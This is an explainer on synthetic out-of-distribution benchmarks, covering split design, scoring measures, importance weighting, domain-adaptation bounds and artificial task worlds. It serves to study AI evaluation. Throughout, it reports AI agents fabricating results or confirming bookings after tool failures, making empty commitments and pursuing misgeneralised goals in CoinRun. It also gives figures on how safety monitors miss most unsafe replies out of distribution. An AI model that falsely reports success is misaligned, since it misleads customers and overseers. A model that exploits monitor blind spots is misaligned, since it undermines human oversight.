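# Synthetic out-of-distribution benchmarks and what they predict about AI safety in deployment

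## What a synthetic out-of-distribution benchmark is

A synthetic out-of-distribution benchmark tests a machine-learning system on artificial cases that differ from its training data in one chosen property. Researchers generate the cases with a program, a template or a language model, and put some values of that property in the training data and others in the test. The score measures how well the system handles values that were absent from training. AI safety researchers use these benchmarks to study failures they expect in unfamiliar situations before a system is released to the public. They disagree about how well a score on generated cases predicts behavior in real use, partly because people use the same score to support different claims.

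### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release a customer service assistant that can call tools, which are outside programs that look up an order or book a seat and send back a result. Sometimes the booking tool fails, and the assistant should then tell the customer that the booking did not go through. Confirming a booking that does not exist would be dishonest and harmful.

The company has few records of such moments, so it has a language model write some. The conversations vary in business domain (flights, banking, parcels or hotels), outcome of the tool call (success or failure) and length (two, six or twenty messages). The model writes 100 conversations for each of the 24 combinations, or 2,400 in total. These are synthetic data because they come from a model instead of real use. The company trains on conversations with successful tool calls and tests on conversations with failed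 ones.

A distribution is the set of cases a model may be given and how often each kind occurs. The 1,200 conversations with successful calls, spread evenly over domains and lengths, represent the training distribution. If the company keeps a random 200 of them out of training and tests on those, the test is in-distribution, because the new conversations come from the same distribution as the training data. The 1,200 conversations with failed calls come from a different distribution, so they are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The outcome of the tool call is the split dimension, the named property that separates training cases from test cases. The conversations with failed calls form a held-out split, because that value of the property never occurs in training. The company could instead have split by domain, training on flights, banking and parcels and testing on hotels.

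A test on held-out prompts from the same benchmark is still in-distribution, though people easily mistake it for an out-of-distribution test. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a safety patch for fine-tuned language models, fits the patch on about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark and scores it on the other 40%, with no overlap. The paper acknowledges that the result measures generalisation within the suite and leaves open whether the patch transfers to a different distribution of prompts.

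*The true test dataset for a generalised task*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends making the test data as different from the training data as possible while staying within the task. For example, to find out whether a system can describe what a program does, one might train it on Python code and test it on Java. Testing on randomly held-out Python code exposes a system that has memorised its training sample, but the Java test also exposes one that has learned only what Python programs tend to do. The post warns that repeatedly tuning a system against the distant test set makes that set part of development, so it is good for only one use or very few.

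The deployment distribution is the conversations that a released assistant actually has, in their actual proportions. Natural shifts are differences between datasets that arose without an experimenter constructing them. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with natural shifts, including tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data and wildlife photographs from new cameras.

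### What exactly changes

Let *x* stand for an input, here the conversation so far, including the tool's output, and *y* for the correct answer. The probability of meeting a given pair is P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*), where P(*x*) is how often the input occurs and P(*y* | *x*) is how likely *y* is to be the correct answer to it. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) used this factorisation in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* to sort more than 400 papers on how language systems generalise.

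In the running example, failed tool calls are a new kind of input, but the assistant should still report what the tool returned. Researchers call this covariate shift.

The proportions can change without anything new appearing. For example, 2% of tool calls might fail in the training data and 20% in the month after release, when a supplier's server breaks down. Koh and colleagues treat the data as a mixture of domains, P = Σ *q*<sub>d</sub>P<sub>d</sub>, in which each domain *d* has its own distribution P<sub>d</sub> and a weight *q*<sub>d</sub>. A change in proportions alters the weights. A held-out split is the extreme case, in which every test domain has a training weight of zero. A monitor that misses 40% of false confirmations may still miss 40% when they become ten times as common, but ten times as many will then reach customers.

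The correct answer can also change while the input stays the same. Suppose the booking tool used to return "pending" for a completed booking but, after an update, returns it for one still awaiting payment. The honest reply to the user is now different. Robustness doesn't help, because the answer the system learned from its training data is now wrong, and it needs to learn about the update. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review.

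Papers use conflicting terms for types of distribution shift. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in the correct answer, and note that others call this "concept shift". *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "label shift" in its more usual sense, a change only in how often each answer occurs.

### What it can test

The company can use the same 2,400 conversations to test a model's own behaviour by cutting each one off before the last reply and letting the assistant write it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, ran an experiment of this kind with 1,024 items, covering 16 fictional business domains and eight types of tool failure. The model had to call a tool, the tool always returned something unusable, and a second model judged whether the reply reported the failure honestly. They tested existing commercial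 and open models, whose training data they did not control. Hupkes and colleagues call this an "assumed shift", meaning that the test may well be unlike the training data but nobody has checked.

The test can also be run on a reward model, which scores replies to steer an assistant's training. The company would compare the reward model's scores for an honest admission of failure and for a false confirmation. If the false confirmation scores higher, training against that reward model will teach the assistant to deceive.

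Monitors read a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flag unsafe ones. The running example is a simplified version of one in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's training data, tool calls always succeed and count as safe. In one of its test sets, the call fails or the tool does not exist, and the assistant pretends the call succeeded. Off-the-shelf monitors have been trained on vast safety datasets, so it is very hard to find a failure that is certainly absent from their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset.

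Finally, a benchmark can test a training method. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* describes training a model to advise users who face ethical dilemmas, then testing it in honeypot scenarios, which are invented situations that give the AI an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of advice improved results as much as training on data much closer to the test, and was 28 times as efficient. The test showed that the method's effect generalised, which is what a developer choosing between training methods wants to know.

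### Why unfamiliar cases matter for safety

Ordinary testing covers ordinary cases well but does badly with rare failures. If an assistant gives a false confirmation once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,200 will contain none nearly nine times in ten. Some failures are harmful because they look like successes. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that received only half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Nothing in the answer would alert the reader to the error. Some situations also arise only after release, when new users and tools appear. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) holds that before a release, a laboratory needs to know how a model will probably behave in real use and where it could bring new risks, as well as what it can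 do.

### The measures

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cases that a system classifies correctly | 940 right out of 1,000 is 94% |
| Misbehaviour rate | Share of responses that show a defined undesired behaviour | 30 false confirmations in 200 replies is 15% |
| Recall at a fixed false positive rate | Share of unsafe cases caught when the alarm threshold lets through a set share of false alarms | At a threshold where 10 of 1,000 honest conversations raise the alarm (1%), 120 of 200 dishonest ones do too: recall is 60% |
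| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Probability that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one; 0.5 is chance | The unsafe case scores higher in 90 of 100 random pairs: 0.90 |
| Rank correlation | Agreement between two orderings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | Four models place 1, 2, 3, 4 on the benchmark and 1, 3, 2, 4 in use: 0.8 |

Accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. If 20 conversations in 1,000 are dishonest, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 98% accurate. Feng and colleagues therefore set the threshold *t* so that only 1% of safe, in-distribution conversations score above it, then count the unsafe conversations that do. One of their monitors caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations from its own training distribution but 0.6% of those in the test set where tools failed or were missing.

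AUROC can also overstate how well a monitor would work in practice, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no company could use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activations to detect conversations where serious harm was possible. Their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets, but on the test datasets it found 43% of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. The datasets differ, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap, but a reader who saw only the AUROC would expect the probe to perform much better.

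### Why developers generate the data, and the doubt about it

The plainest reason to generate test cases is that real failures are scarce. A company that has not released its assistant has no record of the assistant's failures, and one that has released it may have only a handful. Privacy is another reason, because real logs contain names, account numbers and medical complaints, and outside researchers seldom get to see them. The third reason is that generating data lets researchers control how the cases differ. In real logs, conversations with failed tool calls are probably also longer, because customers ask what went wrong, so a monitor may do badly on them because of their length. A generator can hold length constant. Sethi and colleagues gave every domain eight items of every failure type, so a difference between failure types cannot come from a difference in domains. Hupkes and colleagues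 conclude that generating data is often the most precise way to measure a particular aspect of generalisation, since the experimenter controls both the cases and the split.

That control also raises the main doubt about synthetic benchmarks. The author decides what varies, but the generator supplies the rest, including patterns of its own. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, the results contained telltale words that a classifier could have used to pass. They had to generate situations before conversations, then filter out samples that a simple word count could sort. A model may also recognise generated text as a test and behave differently. Koh and colleagues warn more generally, based on work on images, that robustness to synthetic shifts does not necessarily transfer to the shifts that occur in deployment.

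An author's choices directly affect a benchmark's headline numbers. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks in which a tool visibly fails, divided equally among five styles of request. In the original group of three models, the rate of false claims of success reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and was close to zero in three of the other styles. The overall rate was 28.5%. Without the forced-choice tasks, it would have been about 14% for the same models and the same kinds of failure.

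### Ranking, direction and rate

A benchmark score can support three claims about deployment, and they need different evidence.

- **Ranking:** models that do better on the benchmark also do better in deployment.
- **Direction:** when a new version or a safety measure improves the score, behaviour in deployment improves too.
- **Rate:** the misbehaviour rate on the benchmark is the rate in deployment.

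A benchmark score can have predictive validity, meaning that it forecasts behaviour in the setting of interest, for one claim and lack it for another. Suppose two models give false confirmations in 30% and 20% of test conversations, but in 0.3% and 0.2% of real ones. The test ranks the models correctly but overstates both rates by a factor of a hundred. If the rates were instead 2.0% and 2.1% in the test and 2.1% and 2.0% in real use, the test would estimate both rates closely but rank the models in the wrong order.

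Rankings are fragile when models have similar scores. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of runs with a faulty tool, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%. The type of fault explained more of the variation than the model did. Across all the models, the fabrication rate ranged from 6.1% with a locked database to 38.3% with partial data. DeepSeek's lead might well survive a different mix of faults, but the order of the other two is close to chance.

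Synthetic benchmarks seem to predict the direction of a change more reliably than the failure rate itself. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of agents that promise things they cannot do, found failure rates between 35.5% and 59.7% depending on the model, but only about one in four on the subset of mined requests. Although the rate varied widely with the source of the requests, the fixes under study lowered it on every source. OpenAI has tested predictions of direction against real traffic, using an unreleased model to regenerate replies to recorded conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, this method got the trend right 92% of the time. But it starts from real conversations, so that result doesn't show that invented ones would predict as well. An improvement can also be an artefact of what the benchmark leaves out. Zhu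 and colleagues cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 0.8% across six models by making them fill in a form on status and evidence, but every task in the set involved a failure. An assistant that always reported failure, even after a successful booking, would score very well on those tasks despite being useless to customers, so Zhu and colleagues say the benchmark needs matching tasks with working tools.

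The rate claim is the hardest to support, because the benchmark must contain the right cases in the right proportions. Sethi and colleagues measured dishonest replies in 14.1% of trials under a prompt typical of deployment. That figure averages eight equally common failure types, with rates ranging from 45.3% when the tool returned a redacted value to 0.0% when it returned an explicit error or timed out. If nine in ten failures at the customer-service company were explicit errors and timeouts, and the rest were spread evenly over the other six types, the same model would give a dishonest reply after about 1.9% of failures. If every failure were a redaction, the rate would be 45.3%. Sethi and colleagues say their results do not show how failures are distributed in the real world, and the company can learn its own mix only from its own traffic.

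## What theory lets a held-out split say about deployment

Proportions matter in the same way for any property that affects how often a model fails. Suppose the customer service assistant gives a false answer in 2% of short conversations and 20% of long ones. A test set with 1% long conversations will show a misbehaviour rate of 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 20% = 2.18%. If 30% of the conversations in deployment are long, the same model will have a rate of 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4% there.

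### Correcting a score for the deployment mix

A company that knows its deployment mix can correct the score by importance weighting. It gives a test case more weight if cases of that kind are more common in deployment than in the test, and less if they are rarer. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the general formula. Applied to a benchmark, it is

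R<sub>dep</sub> = E<sub>test</sub>[*w*(*x*) · ℓ(*x*)], where *w*(*x*) = p<sub>dep</sub>(*x*) / p<sub>test</sub>(*x*).

R<sub>dep</sub> is the failure rate in deployment, ℓ(*x*) is 1 if the model fails on input *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and E<sub>test</sub> is the average over the test distribution. The formula works because the weight replaces p<sub>test</sub>(*x*) with p<sub>dep</sub>(*x*) in the average. In the example, a short conversation has a weight of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, and a long one has a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30. The weighted average is 7.4%, which is the true failure rate in deployment.

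Kimura and Hino derive the formula under covariate shift, which requires the correct answer to each input to stay the same. A company that sorts its conversations only by length makes a stronger assumption, that long conversations fail as often in deployment as in its test. If real customers get angrier as a conversation goes on, and the assistant fails in 35% of the long conversations, the deployment failure rate is 11.9%, but weighting by length would still give an estimate of 7.4%.

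Large weights also make the estimate unstable. In a test of 1,000 conversations, only ten are long, and each failure among them adds three percentage points to the estimate. About one time in nine, none of the ten will fail, by chance, and the estimate will be near 1.4%. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that a single data point can dominate a weighted result, and that the known guarantees require the average squared weight to be finite, which is often untrue in practice.

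Kimura and Hino describe ways to make the weights less extreme, such as raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. These make the estimate steadier but bias it. In the example, taking the square root of each weight and rescaling the weights to average one gives an expected estimate of 3.1%, less than half the true rate. For a synthetic benchmark, it is better to generate more long conversations. With 500 short and 500 long conversations instead of 990 short and 10 long, the standard error of the weighted estimate falls from 3.8 percentage points to 0.7.

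Weighting fails when the test has no long conversations, because p<sub>test</sub>(*x*) is then zero for every long conversation and the ratio is undefined. The weighted average is exact when the benchmark includes every kind of case that occurs in deployment. When some kinds are missing, it is too low unless the model never fails on them. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for classifier training, and the algebra is the same if the benchmark replaces the training data and deployment replaces the test data. In this example, the short conversations contribute 0.70 × 2% = 1.4%, and the missing 30% of traffic could add between 0 and 30 points. The company can conclude only that the deployment failure rate is between 1.4% and 31.4%.

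Such gaps are typical of the high-dimensional problems that machine learning now addresses, according to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019). They are also hard to notice because, as Fang and colleagues point out, the usual statistical tests for a difference between two datasets give a positive result whether a kind of case is missing or merely rarer. Their remedy takes a small labelled sample from the target distribution and separates the cases that resemble the training data from those that don't. It applies weighting to the first group and averages the second directly. In a toy problem, they spread points over four squares, trained on two and added one labelled point from each of the four. Ordinary weighting worked for one arrangement of the classes and failed completely for another, while their method worked for both. To use the method with a safety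 benchmark, a company would need a labelled sample from deployment, which it doesn't have before release.

### A bound on the error in a new distribution

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask how much worse a classifier can do when it moves from a source distribution, where the correct answers are known, to a target distribution. Let H be the set of classifiers under consideration. For every classifier *h* in H,

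ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) + ½ d<sub>HΔH</sub>(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the target error, the share of target cases that *h* gets wrong. The full version adds a term for the uncertainty from finite samples. For example, a monitor that flags false replies might have flight bookings as its source and hotel bookings as its target.

The **source error**, ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*), is the share of flight conversations that the monitor classifies wrongly. The company can measure it on labelled test cases.

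Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of flight conversations and some share of hotel conversations. The **divergence**, d<sub>HΔH</sub>(S, T), is twice the largest gap between these two shares for any pair. If every pair disagrees about as often on hotels as on flights, a monitor that makes few errors on flights should also make few on hotels.

The **best joint error**, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is large when no classifier in H performs well on both the source and the target.

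The proof compares *h* with the best joint classifier, *h*\*. In the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two differ. The rate at which they differ is at most ½ d<sub>HΔH</sub> higher in the target than in the source, and in the source they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these amounts gives the bound.

The company can approximate the divergence without knowing which replies are false. It trains a second classifier to tell flight conversations from hotel conversations and computes 2(1 − *e*<sub>S</sub> − *e*<sub>T</sub>), where *e*<sub>S</sub> and *e*<sub>T</sub> are the shares of each group that it misclassifies. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the result is zero. If it errs on 5% of each group, which is plausible when one group often mentions airports and the other check-in times, the result is 1.8. Half of that adds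 90 percentage points to the bound, so a monitor with a source error of 1% could have a target error of 91% even if λ were zero. A small result doesn't guarantee a low target error, because this method can underestimate the divergence in the bound, and Ben-David and colleagues note that a valid upper estimate is computationally intractable for linear classifiers.

They had the same trouble with real data when they trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound's numerical value was uninformative. But sources farther from clothing did produce higher errors on clothing, so the theory was useful for ordering the sources, though not for predicting the error rate.

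The best joint error, λ, is a deeper problem because nobody can estimate it without correct answers from the target. Suppose the source comes from before the update that changed the meaning of "pending" and the target from after it, and one conversation in five contains that output followed by a confirmation from the assistant. The confirmation is true in the source and false in the target. The transcripts look identical, so the divergence is zero, but a monitor that makes no errors in the source will misjudge a fifth of the target. Here λ is 0.2, because any answer a classifier gives on those conversations will be wrong in either the source or the target. The company could discover the error only by looking up the bookings.

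Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would not need to transfer a classifier. They leave λ out of their calculations for product reviews, on the reasonable ground that words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017), which develops a related bound, also assumes the corresponding quantity is low and neglects it.

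Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study which assumptions about the two distributions are necessary. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems showing that even when the correct answer to each input never changes and the divergence is small, a learning method may, with high probability, produce a classifier that is wrong more than half the time in the target. In an artificial example, all possible conversations are numbered. The odd-numbered ones are in the source and are all safe, and the even-numbered ones are in the target and are all unsafe. If H contains only classifiers that compare the number with a threshold, they can barely tell the two groups apart, so the divergence is close to zero. A monitor that labels every conversation safe then makes no errors in the source and is always wrong in the target.

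The bound applies to every classifier in H, wherever its training data came from, so the company can treat the held-out split as the source and deployment as the target. The held-out score is then the source error, and the divergence and λ measure how the split differs from deployment. A split that resembles deployment more closely than the training data do may give a tighter bound. But λ still depends on correct answers from deployment, so no split can guarantee anything about an unseen distribution without assuming how the two are related.

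### Models that agree in training and differ elsewhere

A large neural network can represent many rules, and one of them may well work in both distributions. λ is then small, but training may not find that rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Those models can behave very differently from one another on data from other distributions.

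Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs of values fit early case counts equally well, but in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected and the second with about 4.5%. More data from the early weeks would not show which pair is right.

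D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

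They also made 100 versions of the language model BERT by pretraining it five times and fine-tuning each of the five resulting models 20 separate times. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on tests built to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that sentences with many words in common must agree. Scores on any two of these tests were usually only weakly correlated, and the exceptions were mainly pairs that tested the same weakness. The two forms of the spelling-error test had a correlation of 0.8, while the word-overlap test called HANS had correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with the rest.

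These models are small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to today's assistants. Across models of very different strength, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data often rises together. But D'Amour and colleagues also found substantial variation in a larger image model pretrained on far more data, so scale alone did not remove the problem. They conclude that a stress test result describes one trained model, not its architecture or training method. A company that retrains its monitor with a new seed therefore needs to run the held-out tests again, and one that wants to compare training methods should train several models with each.

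Underspecification also limits what a single split can establish. Suppose every false reply in the monitor's training data quotes a wrong price. The monitor might learn to flag replies that contradict the tool's output, or only replies that quote a price missing from it. Both rules get every training case right and still work when the company holds out hotels. Only the first works when the company holds out failed tool calls, because "your booking is confirmed" contradicts an error message without mentioning a price. But that split doesn't distinguish the first rule from one that detects contradictions only in English. A high score eliminates only the rules that would have failed the split.

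### Treating splits as a sample

One way to learn more is to use several splits and treat them as a sample of the shifts that deployment might bring. Let *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>k</sub> be the scores on *k* splits, *r̄* their mean and *s* their standard deviation. A 95% confidence interval for the mean score over all such shifts is

*r̄* ± *t*<sub>k−1</sub> · *s*/√*k*,

where *t*<sub>k−1</sub> comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.78 for five splits and 2.09 for twenty.

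Suppose a monitor catches 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 10% of unsafe conversations on five held-out types of failure, with 200 conversations of each type. The mean is 60% and the standard deviation is 31.6 points, so the interval runs from about 21% to 99%. Pooling the 1,000 conversations and ignoring the types would give a narrower interval of 57% to 63%, but that interval only estimates how the monitor would do on more conversations of the same five types in equal numbers.

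The number of conversations matters much less than the number of types. If true scores vary between types with variance τ², and each of *k* types has *n* conversations with variance σ², the variance of the mean is τ²/*k* + σ²/(*kn*). Adding conversations of each type shrinks only the second term. With 2,000 conversations of each type instead of 200, and the same five scores, the interval would still run from 21% to 99%. With twenty types and the same spread, it would extend about 15 points on either side of the mean.

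This interval is only for the average over many shifts. A company often wants to predict the score on the next shift alone, and the margin for that prediction is *t*<sub>k−1</sub> · *s* · √(1 + 1/*k*). In the example this is 96 points, so the five results are compatible with almost any score on a sixth type of failure. Both formulas assume roughly bell-shaped scores, which is a poor approximation for five percentages, but a better method would still leave large uncertainty.

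A more serious assumption is that the splits resemble random draws from the shifts a system will meet in deployment. But benchmark designers choose failures they have thought of, can generate and can grade. The average score will be too pessimistic if they choose the failures most likely to break a monitor, and probably too optimistic if they choose the easiest to write. Several splits that test the same weakness, like BERT's two spelling tests, also provide less evidence than the same number of independent splits. Testing across twenty business domains samples only domains, so it doesn't measure how a system will handle a new kind of tool failure.

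### When the test finds no failures

A benchmark may also find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. It equals 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or about 3/*n* when *n* is large. This "rule of three" works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

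After 1,200 test conversations with no false confirmations, the upper limit on their rate is about 0.25%. At that rate, a million real conversations of the same kind could still include up to 2,500 false confirmations. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 test conversations with no false confirmations.

A company can easily generate 30,000 conversations, but they may not be independent. If a language model writes 1,000 paraphrases of each of 30 scenarios, and the assistant nearly always behaves the same way across the paraphrases of one scenario, there are only about 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is near 10%. The rule also applies only to the distribution that the company sampled. If every trial was a short conversation, even a million trials without a failure put no limit on the failure rate in long conversations.

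The same calculation applies to whole splits. Suppose a model passes all five held-out splits, and the splits are random draws from the shifts in deployment. Here *n* is too small for the approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45% on the share of future shifts that would cause a failure.

### Which dimensions matter

All of this assumes that someone can list the dimensions along which cases may differ. With photographs, an experimenter can vary the lighting, angle or camera. Text has no agreed list. Length and language are easy to measure, but a model may have learned to be honest only when somebody could check the answer. The dimension that matters would then be whether a lie can be detected, and a benchmark author who hadn't thought of it would leave it constant.

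A benchmark also cannot test every combination of properties. Twenty yes-or-no properties give more than a million combinations, so the company's 2,400 conversations could cover at most 0.23% of them. Critics therefore doubt that "far from the training data" has a clear meaning for language models, even if some examples are obviously familiar and others obviously strange. There are three main replies.

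One way to define unfamiliar text is by its perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts it. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*<sub>i</sub>), where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. Perplexity needs no list of dimensions and works on any text. But this definition is close to circular, and perplexity often measures the wrong thing for safety. A message full of typing errors has high perplexity and may be harmless, while "your booking is confirmed" is highly predictable even when the booking failed. Perplexity can pick out garbled or exotic inputs, but it does little to identify ordinary-looking situations in which a model will misbehave.

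Another approach is to measure distance between a model's internal activations, for instance from a new conversation to the average of the training conversations, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. This can detect differences in meaning as well as wording. Ben-David and colleagues' classifier for telling two domains apart can also run on activations. But the result depends on the model and the layer, and in spaces with thousands of dimensions almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles, so everyday intuitions about distance are unreliable. A classifier might also separate synthetic from real conversations by style alone, giving a large distance even if the assistant behaved identically on both. Activation distance is most useful for finding real conversations that no test case resembles, which people must then read to learn whether the difference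 matters.

The most practical reply is to choose the dimensions from failures that have already happened. For example, researchers noticed that models relied on shared words, so they wrote sentences on which that shortcut fails. D'Amour and colleagues ran these tests on BERT. Such a split separates a rule known to be bad from the intended one, which splits based on perplexity or activation distance are not guaranteed to do. But someone has to notice a failure before building a split from it. Britain's AI Security Institute observes in its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, that infinitely many functions fit any training set and diverge elsewhere. It adds that most explanations of out-of-distribution failures in language models are made after the fact, with no theory that could have predicted them. Splits built from past failures can therefore show whether a new model repeats them, but they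 are a poor sample of the failures still to come.

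## Experiments in artificial task worlds

An experimenter who invents a small task world can list every way in which its cases differ, which nobody can do for real conversations. She writes a program that generates all the cases, then trains a model from scratch on those that leave out one factor, such as a combination of commands or an input length. If the model fails on the withheld cases, she can add that factor to the training data and see whether the failure goes away. No other design gives as much control, but the resulting models have little in common with a deployed assistant.

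### SCAN and CoinRun

An early example from language research is SCAN, a set of navigation commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network reads a command and must write the matching actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP four times. In one split, the training data include commands such as "run twice" and "walk and look", but "jump" appears only on its own. The test includes "jump twice" and "walk and jump". Anyone who knows what "twice" means can work out that "jump twice" is JUMP JUMP.

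*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that the recurrent networks of the time were 100% accurate on a random split of the commands but 12.5% accurate on the jump split. Convolutional networks later did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were not systematic, which suggests that the networks had not fully mastered any of the rules.

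A train-test split can also fail to measure the ability it was designed to test. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed SCAN, so that a network had to recover the command from the actions. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed task. Results on synthetic tests can differ from results on human-written ones too.

CoinRun applies the same design to goals. In this platform game, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and gets a reward only for collecting a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so agents could earn the reward by learning either to get the coin or to reach the end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran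 to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation and counted it separately from cases where the agent died or got stuck. The distinction matters for safety because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that is incompetent.

This failure is hard to see from the raw score alone. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent was probably collecting coins that happened to lie in its path. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with a modest change to the training levels, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each one, and the agent learned to collect it wherever it appeared.

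### DataAlchemy

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial task world called DataAlchemy to test whether those steps reflect reasoning or imitate patterns from training.

The world consists of strings of two to six letters and operations on them. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter to the end. A typical problem gives a string and two operations, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the answer. For APPL with F1 followed by F2, the intermediate string is NCCY and the answer is CCYN. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on such problems, then varied the task, the length and the format.

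The task splits change which operations appear in training:

| Split | Example of training | Example of test | Whole chain correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| New combination | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| One new operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Only new operations | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

The last two results are unsurprising, because a model that has never seen F2 cannot have learned what it does. The result for the new combination is more informative. The models got the intermediate string right every time but almost always got the answer wrong, because they continued with a combination they had seen in training. One model, trained only on F1 followed by F2, had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2 instead of F1 and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because moving a letter 13 places twice returns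 it to where it started.

Zhao and colleagues traced even the 0.01% to coincidence, because F1 and F2 happen to give the same output on strings such as ANAN. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

A test that scored only the answers would sometimes have missed the problem. Models trained on F1 followed by F2, and tested on F2 followed by F1, got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model could follow the old order and still reach the right answer. Zhao and colleagues then paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, so that order mattered, and the models got 0% of the answers right on the swapped order.

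For the length split, the models trained on strings of four letters. They got 100% of those right and none of the strings with two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model answered with four letters. The failures were partly due to how the researchers prepared the training text. The models did better on other lengths when the researchers joined texts together and cut them into segments, which exposed the models to a range of lengths, but padding every text to a fixed size did not help. The models also did well on the numbers of steps in their training mix and badly on others.

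For the format split, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the test problems. Accuracy fell steadily as they altered more symbols, and insertions lowered it the most. This split is less clean than the others because some edits change the length of a problem as well as its format. Deleting one of two operations, for instance, turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem.

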